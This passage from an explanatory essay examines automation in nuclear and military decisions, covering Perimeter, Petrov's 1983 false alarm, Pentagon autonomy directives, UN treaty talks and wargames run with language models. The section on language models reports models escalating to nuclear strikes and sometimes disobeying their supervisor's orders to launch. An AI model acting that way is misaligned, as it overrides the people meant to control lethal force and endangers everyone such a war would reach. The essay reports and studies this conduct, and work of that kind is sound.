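Later accounts mostly say that a person made the final decision to launch, but they differ on how many people were involved. The journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers in the bunker, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, relaying the Wired article, describes a single man. Hoffman also wrote that Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. These descriptions are consistent if people made the decision to launch and machines did everything before and after it.

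Even so, the officers in the bunker would have had little basis for judgement. They would have known that the sensors indicated explosions and that Moscow didn't answer, but both reports would have come from the same system. Although the officers were in the loop, they would have lacked the independent information that makes a human check valuable.

Yarynich thought Perimeter's main benefit was that it calmed Soviet leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait. This benefit didn't require the enemy to know about the system, but deterrence did. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and outsiders learned of it only in the early 1990s, so much of its deterrent value was lost. No evidence has emerged that it ever stopped a Soviet leader from launching too soon.

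Perimeter may also be less effective than it seems. According to the blog Russian Defense Policy, Viktor Yesin, a former commander in the rocket forces, told a Russian weekly that the system still worked and had even been improved, but that Russia would have few missiles left to launch by the time it was used.

### An American version

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American specialists in deterrence, argue in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that new weapons leave the president too little time to respond. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and a submarine-launched missile about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. They suggest that the president choose responses in advance and that artificial intelligence detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct it.

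They acknowledge that this would be "far more" than a dead man's switch. Perimeter waits for explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, whereas their system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, while the president might still be alive and reachable. It would therefore have to identify an attack correctly from warning data alone, which is where false alarms occur.

Lowther and McGiffin list three alternatives to automation. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by moving missiles around on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own weapons close to its adversaries, so that they faced the same shortage of time and had a reason to negotiate. The first alternative weakens the case for automation, because a country whose missiles will survive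 doesn't need to answer within six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin object that it means accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the leadership. But launching sooner would save people only if it destroyed missiles the enemy had yet to fire, since it couldn't stop those already on their way.

They also concede that artificial intelligence is "no panacea" and that it can't learn nuclear war through repeated practice, as a program learns Go. They mostly want the United States to take the shrinking decision time seriously, whichever option it picks. A month later, O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that an American Dead Hand "should remain a dead issue".

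### Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites, when the computer indicated that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Relations with the United States were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner carrying 269 people three weeks before. Podvig (2025) notes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the Soviet arsenal at its peak had thousands of warheads ready for use at short notice.

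Petrov's job was to pass such warnings up the chain of command. He judged this one false and waited for confirmation. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles instead of five, that he didn't trust the new satellite system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the warning. No missiles arrived, because the satellite system had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

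Petrov drew on knowledge the computer didn't have, including what an American first strike would probably look like. A system that launched whenever the satellites reported missiles would have started a nuclear war that night. Perimeter, which wasn't yet in service, would not have launched, because no nuclear weapons had exploded. The case is therefore strong evidence against automatic launch on warning, but much weaker evidence against automatic retaliation after an attack.

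The Petrov incident is also only one case. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. In January 1995 an alarm did reach Russia's leaders, when Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket. The alert activated the nuclear briefcases of President Boris Yeltsin, his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who followed the rocket on their terminals and held an emergency conference. The crisis ended after about eight minutes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*.

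These cases prove very little about how reliable people are. One false alarm without a launch is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a chance of up to 95 per cent that people would launch in response to such an alarm. Five in a row would still be compatible with a chance of 45 per cent. The record may also leave out the worst failures, because if an officer had launched in response to a false alarm, there might be nobody left to study the case. No officer has faced a real attack, so we also don't know how often people would dismiss a true warning.

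A programmer could have turned Petrov's reasoning into a rule to ignore any warning of fewer than 20 missiles unless radar confirmed it. But someone would have had to think of the rule beforehand, and an enemy who learned of it could have launched only 19 missiles at first.

People can also rely on a computer program whose output confirms their fears. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selected data that matched what they already believed about American aggression. Its results contributed to a second scare in 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Keeping the decision with people gives less protection if a biased program has already shaped what they believe.

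### Automation as a threat

A state could also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten others. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other one has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer similarly gives up the ability to back down, which puts pressure on the other side to do so.

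Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on 800 British adults in 2023. They read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatened nuclear strikes if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Half were told that Putin would make the final decision, and half that a computer would. Those told about the computer rated the chance of a nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher than the others did. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat, at 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent.

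The researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 members of the public and 117 members of Parliament, using wording that made the computer's role less absolute. They call the evidence across all three studies "somewhat inconsistent". Participants also learned that Western intelligence had confirmed the system was on, which a real government might be unable to find out. Still, the result counts against the claim that automatic retaliation keeps the peace. The automated threat in this scenario protects an invasion, so the certainty that deters an attack on the homeland can also help an aggressor keep territory it has taken.

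### When automated forces react to each other

Most automated weapons are not nuclear, but they could still widen a conflict that nobody wanted. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed drones that return fire automatically. One drone mistakes a warning shot for an attack and fires, the other side's drones fire back, and the exchange continues.

Let R be the average number of automatic attacks that each attack sets off. If R is 0.8, one mistaken shot leads to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 attacks in total, and the exchange dies out. If R is 1.5 and each round takes ten seconds, the twelfth round of replies comes two minutes after the first shot and consists of about 130 attacks.

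Whether people need to intervene depends on R, and speed determines how much time they have to do it. An officer who has to approve return fire can lower R by holding back, though an angry or frightened one might raise it. R also depends on the weapon's purpose. A ship's gun that only destroys incoming missiles gives the enemy little to respond to, but a system that also strikes the launcher gives the enemy a reason to strike back. A state can therefore automate interception, for which a person may be too slow, without automating retaliation.

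Schwartz and Horowitz cite the 2010 stock market crash as a warning about machine speed. The crash resembles an exchange of fire between automated weapons in that competing programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow, and their owners could not test them together beforehand because rivals don't share software.

Financial markets have safeguards that war lacks. As Scharre noted, nobody can halt a war as an exchange halts trading. Nor can anyone undo the sinking of a ship, as an exchange can cancel trades made at absurd prices. A state's own circuit breaker might allow three automatic replies before a person has to approve the next, but the state has to accept that the enemy may not stop. In one respect, though, the comparison with markets overstates the danger, because trading programs buy and sell all day, whereas most weapons rarely fire and commanders can keep them switched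 off until they need them.

### A wargame with thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame run by the American research organisation RAND. It was set in a future East Asian crisis in which the United States, China and Japan had widely adopted autonomous weapons. The players gave their weapons more or less autonomy to signal how determined they were, and the speed of these systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended.

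Using autonomy as a signal is risky because the weapons keep following their instructions after the situation has changed. A government may switch its drones to automatic as a gesture, but its opponent may see only a force that is now more likely to shoot. The players' experience also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, because a state shows it is serious by putting its own people in danger.

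In this exploratory game, human players imagined how the machines would behave. The game identifies a way a war could grow, but can't show how often that would happen.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have since let software make the decisions in such games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put large language models, programs that generate text, in charge of eight invented nations. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in a neutral scenario, an invasion and a cyberattack. Each day the models chose from actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences.

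*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare, but most of the models chose violent or nuclear actions at least occasionally. These models date from 2023, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. A later experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025), which the paper also summarises, found similar problems in 12 newer models. Better reasoning did not remove these problems, and models sometimes disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

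In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest for resources and a threat to a regime's survival. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one and showed this only to that model.

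Payne ran 21 games totalling 329 turns. In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield.

| Share of each model's games in which it reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of all-out nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear attack | 0% | 7% | 14% |

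The last row represents three attacks. Payne writes that Gemini chose one and that the accident rule caused GPT-5.2's two by raising a lesser choice to the maximum. In some footnotes, however, he says GPT-5.2 chose all-out war.

The models could reduce their violence, but none ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

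GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but won 75 per cent when there was one. A military that tested such a model only in open-ended crises could therefore conclude that it was cautious. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

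The rules of the game also explain some of the violence. In each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. A human player trying to win under these rules might use nuclear weapons too, and Payne had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues, whom Payne cites, compared language models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

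Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and developers have released newer models since. He also notes that nobody proposes letting language models decide on nuclear war. The more realistic danger is that a model advises a leader who has minutes to choose and is inclined to accept its advice. His games can't measure how likely that leader would be to overrule the model.

### Does sparing soldiers make force easier to choose?

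Machines can also affect the decision to go to war. Voters and leaders hesitate to send soldiers who may be killed. Critics argue that if machines take the soldiers' place, governments will use force more often and for weaker reasons.

In the 2011 air campaign over Libya, the low risk to American forces helped remove a legal check on the use of force as well as a political one. American law limits how long a president can keep forces in "hostilities" without the approval of Congress. The Obama administration argued that the operation didn't count as hostilities, partly because there were no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties. But the campaign used piloted aircraft as well as drones, so what mattered was the safety of American forces rather than whether the aircraft had pilots on board.

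Surveys support the argument only in part. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), Walsh and Schulzke used experiments to measure how drones change Americans' support for military action, and found effects that varied with the circumstances. Such surveys measure what people say about an imagined operation, and a government's decision to use force also depends on its allies, its aims and the enemy's likely response.

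Nearly all of this evidence is about moving people away from the fighting, which remotely piloted drones have already done. Letting software choose the targets would save few additional soldiers' lives. It could still lower the threshold for using force, because a military that doesn't need dozens of people for every drone can operate more drones and fight in more places at once.

A lower threshold for using force isn't always bad. A government that won't risk its own troops to stop a massacre might send machines. Governments that could send machines instead of troops would probably use force more often, but whether this does more harm depends on which additional wars they would fight.

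### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Defenders of uncrewed weapons reply that such weapons may keep a crisis from escalating. A state's leaders can treat the loss of a drone as damage to property, but if they lose a crew, they face grieving families and demands for revenge.

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off. He said he had learned that the strikes might kill about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. He also said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board.

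*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested the same idea in simulated crises where national security professionals had to respond after an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who had lost a drone retaliated less severely. This is stronger evidence than a single president's explanation, although the players, unlike a president, didn't have to answer to voters.

Losing a crew doesn't always lead to retaliation. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American surveillance plane, killing all 31 people on board, and President Nixon did not strike back. The absence of a crew also gives little protection against retaliation, since Trump at first approved the attack in the 2019 case.

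Using drones may draw states into more confrontations but make each one less likely to become a war. If states that use drones get into three times as many confrontations, and each is only a quarter as likely to become a war, the overall risk of war falls by a quarter. With five times as many confrontations, it rises by a quarter. Researchers have some evidence for the direction of each effect but not for its size, so nobody knows which is larger. Opponents may also shoot down drones more often once they learn that doing so has few consequences.

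### Promises to keep nuclear decisions human

Governments have gone further in promising human control of nuclear weapons than of any other kind. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision itself, the first such statement their countries had made together. The US Congress wrote a similar policy into a defence law the following month. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of artificial intelligence in nuclear command, though its resolutions don't bind states.

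The 2022 promise covers more than the 2024 promise made in Lima, which concerns only the decision itself. A state could use early-warning software that reports five missiles, or a model that recommends a response, and still keep the Lima promise, because both inform the decision without making it. This would be true even if the state's leader had only minutes to consider what the software reported. If the later accounts are right, Perimeter would also comply, since an officer in a bunker makes the final choice.

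None of these statements provides for inspections, which would be difficult. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable instrument can show whether a launch system requires a person's approval, and a state could change the software after the inspectors left. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, so the two largest nuclear powers now have no arms-control agreement in force to which they could add such a rule.

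## What current rules require of the human

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but armed forces that use them must still obey the law of war. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, that law requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Most rules on what people must do were written by governments for their own forces. The best known is US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from 2012.

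### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

A Department of Defense directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also covers weapons that people only supervise and weapons that nobody supervises, and sets conditions for developing both, so it does not require a human in the loop, although many people think it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the required judgment is about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not involve controlling it by hand. A captain who switches a Phalanx to automatic when missiles approach can meet this requirement, as can an officer who launches a Harpy after studying the area it will search.

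The Defense Department revised its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in January 2023. Horowitz, whose office led the work, said one aim was to make sure people inside and outside the Pentagon understood the directive the same way (Breaking Defense, *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, 2023). The revised directive still requires commanders and operators to use these weapons with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive*, 2023).

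The word "appropriate" lets the requirement vary with the time available, unlike a rule demanding approval for every shot. But the flexible wording makes the requirement hard to enforce, because the directive doesn't state how long a person must spend on a decision or what evidence they must see. A military could argue that a 20-second check was appropriate for a target it considered minor.

### Testing and review

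The directive is more specific about engineering. Testers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

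These duties are meant to make unintended engagements rarer and less damaging. The 2012 text, which FAS quotes, defines an unintended engagement as one that damages people or objects "that human operators did not intend to be the targets". The definition includes civilian harm beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The text lists jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the possible causes.

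Some of the accidents described earlier might not have happened if the army had met these requirements. Clear status displays and procedures could have prevented the confusion over "ready" that, in Hawley's account, led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. Realistic testing would have revealed the clock error at Dhahran only if the testers had run the computer for four days. Testing the Patriot could not have revealed the broken IFF equipment on the Tornado.

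Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided that they don't select people as targets. Exempt weapons must still pass the tests. The exemption for defensive weapons covers the kind of task for which the argument from speed is strongest, but it would probably also cover a new version of Patriot, which provides some of the best evidence that supervision can fail.

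The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. A legislative text from the U.S. Congress, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would require the department to give notice of these waivers. Notice would show legislators whether waivers were becoming routine, though it wouldn't by itself make a weapon safer.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

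In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new doctrine on how American forces choose their targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document and reported on it in June, in an article carried by NDTV. A chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop" and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

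The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It says that AI-enhanced decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. It keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This seems to conflict with the use of the Phalanx and Patriot's automatic mode, which the Pentagon's definition classes as autonomous. The statement may still be accurate if the official didn't count their older software as AI, or didn't consider a single shot at a missile a critical operational decision. The official was describing the present, so the statement doesn't necessarily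 conflict with the chapter Bloomberg quoted, which describes the future. But a promise about "critical" decisions gives little protection unless the department says which decisions are critical.

The directive may change too. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered a yearly review. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the 2023 directive is still the latest publicly known version, though the department could have issued an update quietly, as it did with the doctrine.

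The memorandum doesn't require a human in the loop either. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". This definition is close to Scharre's idea of a person as a fail-safe, who can stop a weapon from repeating a mistake but may not prevent the first one.

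### Pressure to test faster

Written requirements reduce risk only if people have the time and staff to meet them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, whose auditors had investigated the Patriot failure at Dhahran under the agency's former name, published a survey of ten officials, each from a different Pentagon AI project. The projects included tools to identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results:

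- Six officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

The principles come from a 2021 memo and don't have the force of a department instruction. Some projects were also at an early stage, and the department has more than 300, so ten answers can't show how common these gaps are. The staffing shortage is clearer, since the office that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

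Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has ordered faster approval of counter-drone weapons. His memo of 28 September 2026 says that lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials may grant interim approval if tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon.

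Weighing the risk of delay makes sense, because people may die while a useful defence awaits approval. But a weapon that mistakes a helicopter for a drone could kill the helicopter's crew. A greater worry is that the memo bars services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Someone has to recognise that a change is material, and the army failed to do so with the long running times at Dhahran.

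### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American company Anthropic, which provides AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks, tried to set its own limits on their use. The military used the tools in its operations against Iran. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed because the company insisted that its technology wasn't yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that people should make the final decision to use force.

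The government objects to a supplier restricting what it may lawfully do. The June memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or materially alter an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, although agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many observers see the clause on ending contracts as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. The memorandum turns the government's side of that argument into a general policy for suppliers, though it doesn't decide the legal battle itself.

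Anthropic's reliability condition rests on the limits of current technology, so better software could eventually meet it. To check whether it does, testers would need an error rate for a particular task, such as telling military lorries from civilian ones while an enemy tries to disguise them. The condition matters little for a Phalanx, whose algorithm can rely on measurements such as speed and altitude. Anthropic's other condition, that a human make the final decision, would still apply even if the software became very accurate. But unless that condition also guaranteed the person time and evidence, officers could satisfy it by spending 20 seconds approving each name on a list.

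The government also has a legitimate safety concern. If a company switched off software during an attack, the effect on a ship's defence might be the same as jamming. A restriction that both sides agree on beforehand is less dangerous, because commanders can plan for it. Agencies can also avoid such a restriction easily, since the memorandum tells them to buy AI models from several suppliers, and one may accept work that another refuses.

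### Software that only advises

Horowitz thinks that people trusting decision software too much may be a larger danger than weapons that act without people. His experiment with Kahn and the reports about Lavender and Minab give this view some support.

Directive 3000.09 does little about this danger because it covers weapons. The missiles that hit the Minab school could have passed every test in the directive, because the error was in a database. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

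CSIS's proposal to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system would close this gap. The Pentagon would then presumably have to test targeting software realistically, which could include checking how it handles outdated records. But it is hard to decide what counts as part of the weapon. If a map, a database and a program that sorts messages all count because they affect the choice of target, senior officials will have too many systems to review properly. A narrower rule could cover only software that proposes or ranks specific targets.

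Nguyen and Horowitz note that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than an outside regulator, accountable for AI. Commanders know the mission and can act on what they learn. But they also set the pace of the attack, so the person who decides whether 20 seconds is enough may also want a thousand targets by morning.

### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

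The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed requiring human supervision of these other weapons and limiting their targets, the area, duration and scale of their use, and the situations in which armed forces may use them. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped found, would ban weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and restrict others.

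The United States, Russia and Israel oppose a binding treaty. Governments that oppose one generally argue that the existing law of war is sufficient. That law already forbids an attack on a school, whether a person or a machine chooses the target. The ICRC replies that commanders can't apply the law properly if they can't predict or limit what a weapon will do. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether a general duty is enough or whether armed forces also need specific limits before they launch.

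Ukraine depends more on AI-guided drones than almost any other country, yet it was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. A protocol that restricted only target selection might not have limited Ukraine's drone use much, since most of its guided drones reportedly fly to a target that a pilot has already marked.

British policy may be changing. In 2022 Britain said it opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* briefly mentions a Financial Times report that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. This second-hand mention of a possible change is not enough to show that British policy has changed.

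The convention's members held their seventh review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced the organisers to cancel several meetings, and that the talks ran overnight into Saturday morning.

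The conference gave the experts two years to develop an "instrument", a word that covers both treaties and voluntary rules, and to recommend whether it should be binding. It didn't agree to negotiate a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Critics including Human Rights Watch saw only another postponement.

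The treaty has much more support at the UN General Assembly. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its disarmament committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. At least 35 of those states must be outside the convention, which has 128 members. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where no single state could block it, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

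States' votes in the General Assembly are also a poor guide to what they do with their weapons. In late 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, for further exchanges on military AI. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those against. It also adopted a resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain and France voted against that resolution, though all three had pledged human control of nuclear decisions in 2022. They may have objected to other parts of the text, such as its reference to eliminating nuclear weapons.

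The UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals may get autonomous weapons that target people unless states ban them. A treaty could do less about this risk than about the others its supporters mention. A ban could keep such weapons out of state arsenals, from which groups might steal or buy them, but it would do less to stop a group from adding software to a commercial drone.

### Approval, limits or proof

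Most of these proposals combine three kinds of rule: a person must approve every attack, the weapon may attack only certain targets in a certain place for a certain time, and its makers must prove that it is reliable before anyone uses it. Suppose an armed drone searches a road for an hour, finds no military vehicles and passes 500 civilian ones. It would wrongly attack 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000, and each error is independent.

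| Rule | Chance of at least one wrongful attack |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| A person approves each attack and stops 35% of the wrong ones | 28% |
| A person approves each attack and stops 80% of the wrong ones | 10% |
| The search may last only ten minutes | 8% |
| Tests must show an error rate of 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| The 35% approver, the ten-minute limit and the lower error rate together | 0.5% |

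These figures are invented, so they can't show which rule is best. In this example, a weak approver helps less than a strict time limit, and the rules work much better together than alone. The last row is correct only if the approver catches the same share of errors after better testing as before. That share could fall if engineers have removed the obvious mistakes and left the ones that also fool people. With the time limit, the drone will also find fewer real targets, because it searches for only a sixth as long.

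Human approval protects best against unforeseen problems, such as the church steeple in Serbia, but only if the approver has enough time and independent information. Inspectors could check both from records of what the approver saw and how long they took. Sixty approvals in 20 minutes, for example, would be strong evidence that the approver had too little time. But the military keeps these records and could alter them, and inspectors can't tell from a drone's wreckage whether anyone approved its target.

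Limits on targets, place and time reduce how many people and objects a faulty weapon can reach, but they don't help civilians inside the permitted area. Some limits are easier to verify than human approval because they depend on hardware. An inspector can measure a fuel tank, count the rounds in a magazine or test a self-destruct timer. If a drone attacks far outside a declared zone, other countries may be able to prove it. A ban on targeting people is harder to check, because a software update could switch a drone from hunting vehicles to hunting people.

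Requiring proof of reliability addresses ordinary errors and, if the tests are realistic, some unfamiliar conditions. It is the only one of the three rules that improves the machine itself. It offers little protection against a new enemy trick or an outdated target list, and engineers would have to repeat the tests after each important software change. Independent testers could verify the results with objects the developers had never seen, but they would need a very large number of objects to confirm a low error rate. States are unlikely to show such tests to rivals, who could learn from them how to deceive the weapon.

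States have already agreed on numbers of this kind for one weapon that has no human in the loop. Under the convention's amended protocol on mines, no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. An engineer can test this by laying mines and checking them after 30 and 120 days. For a drone that hunts vehicles, states would first have to agree on which vehicles, roads, weather and disguises to test it against.
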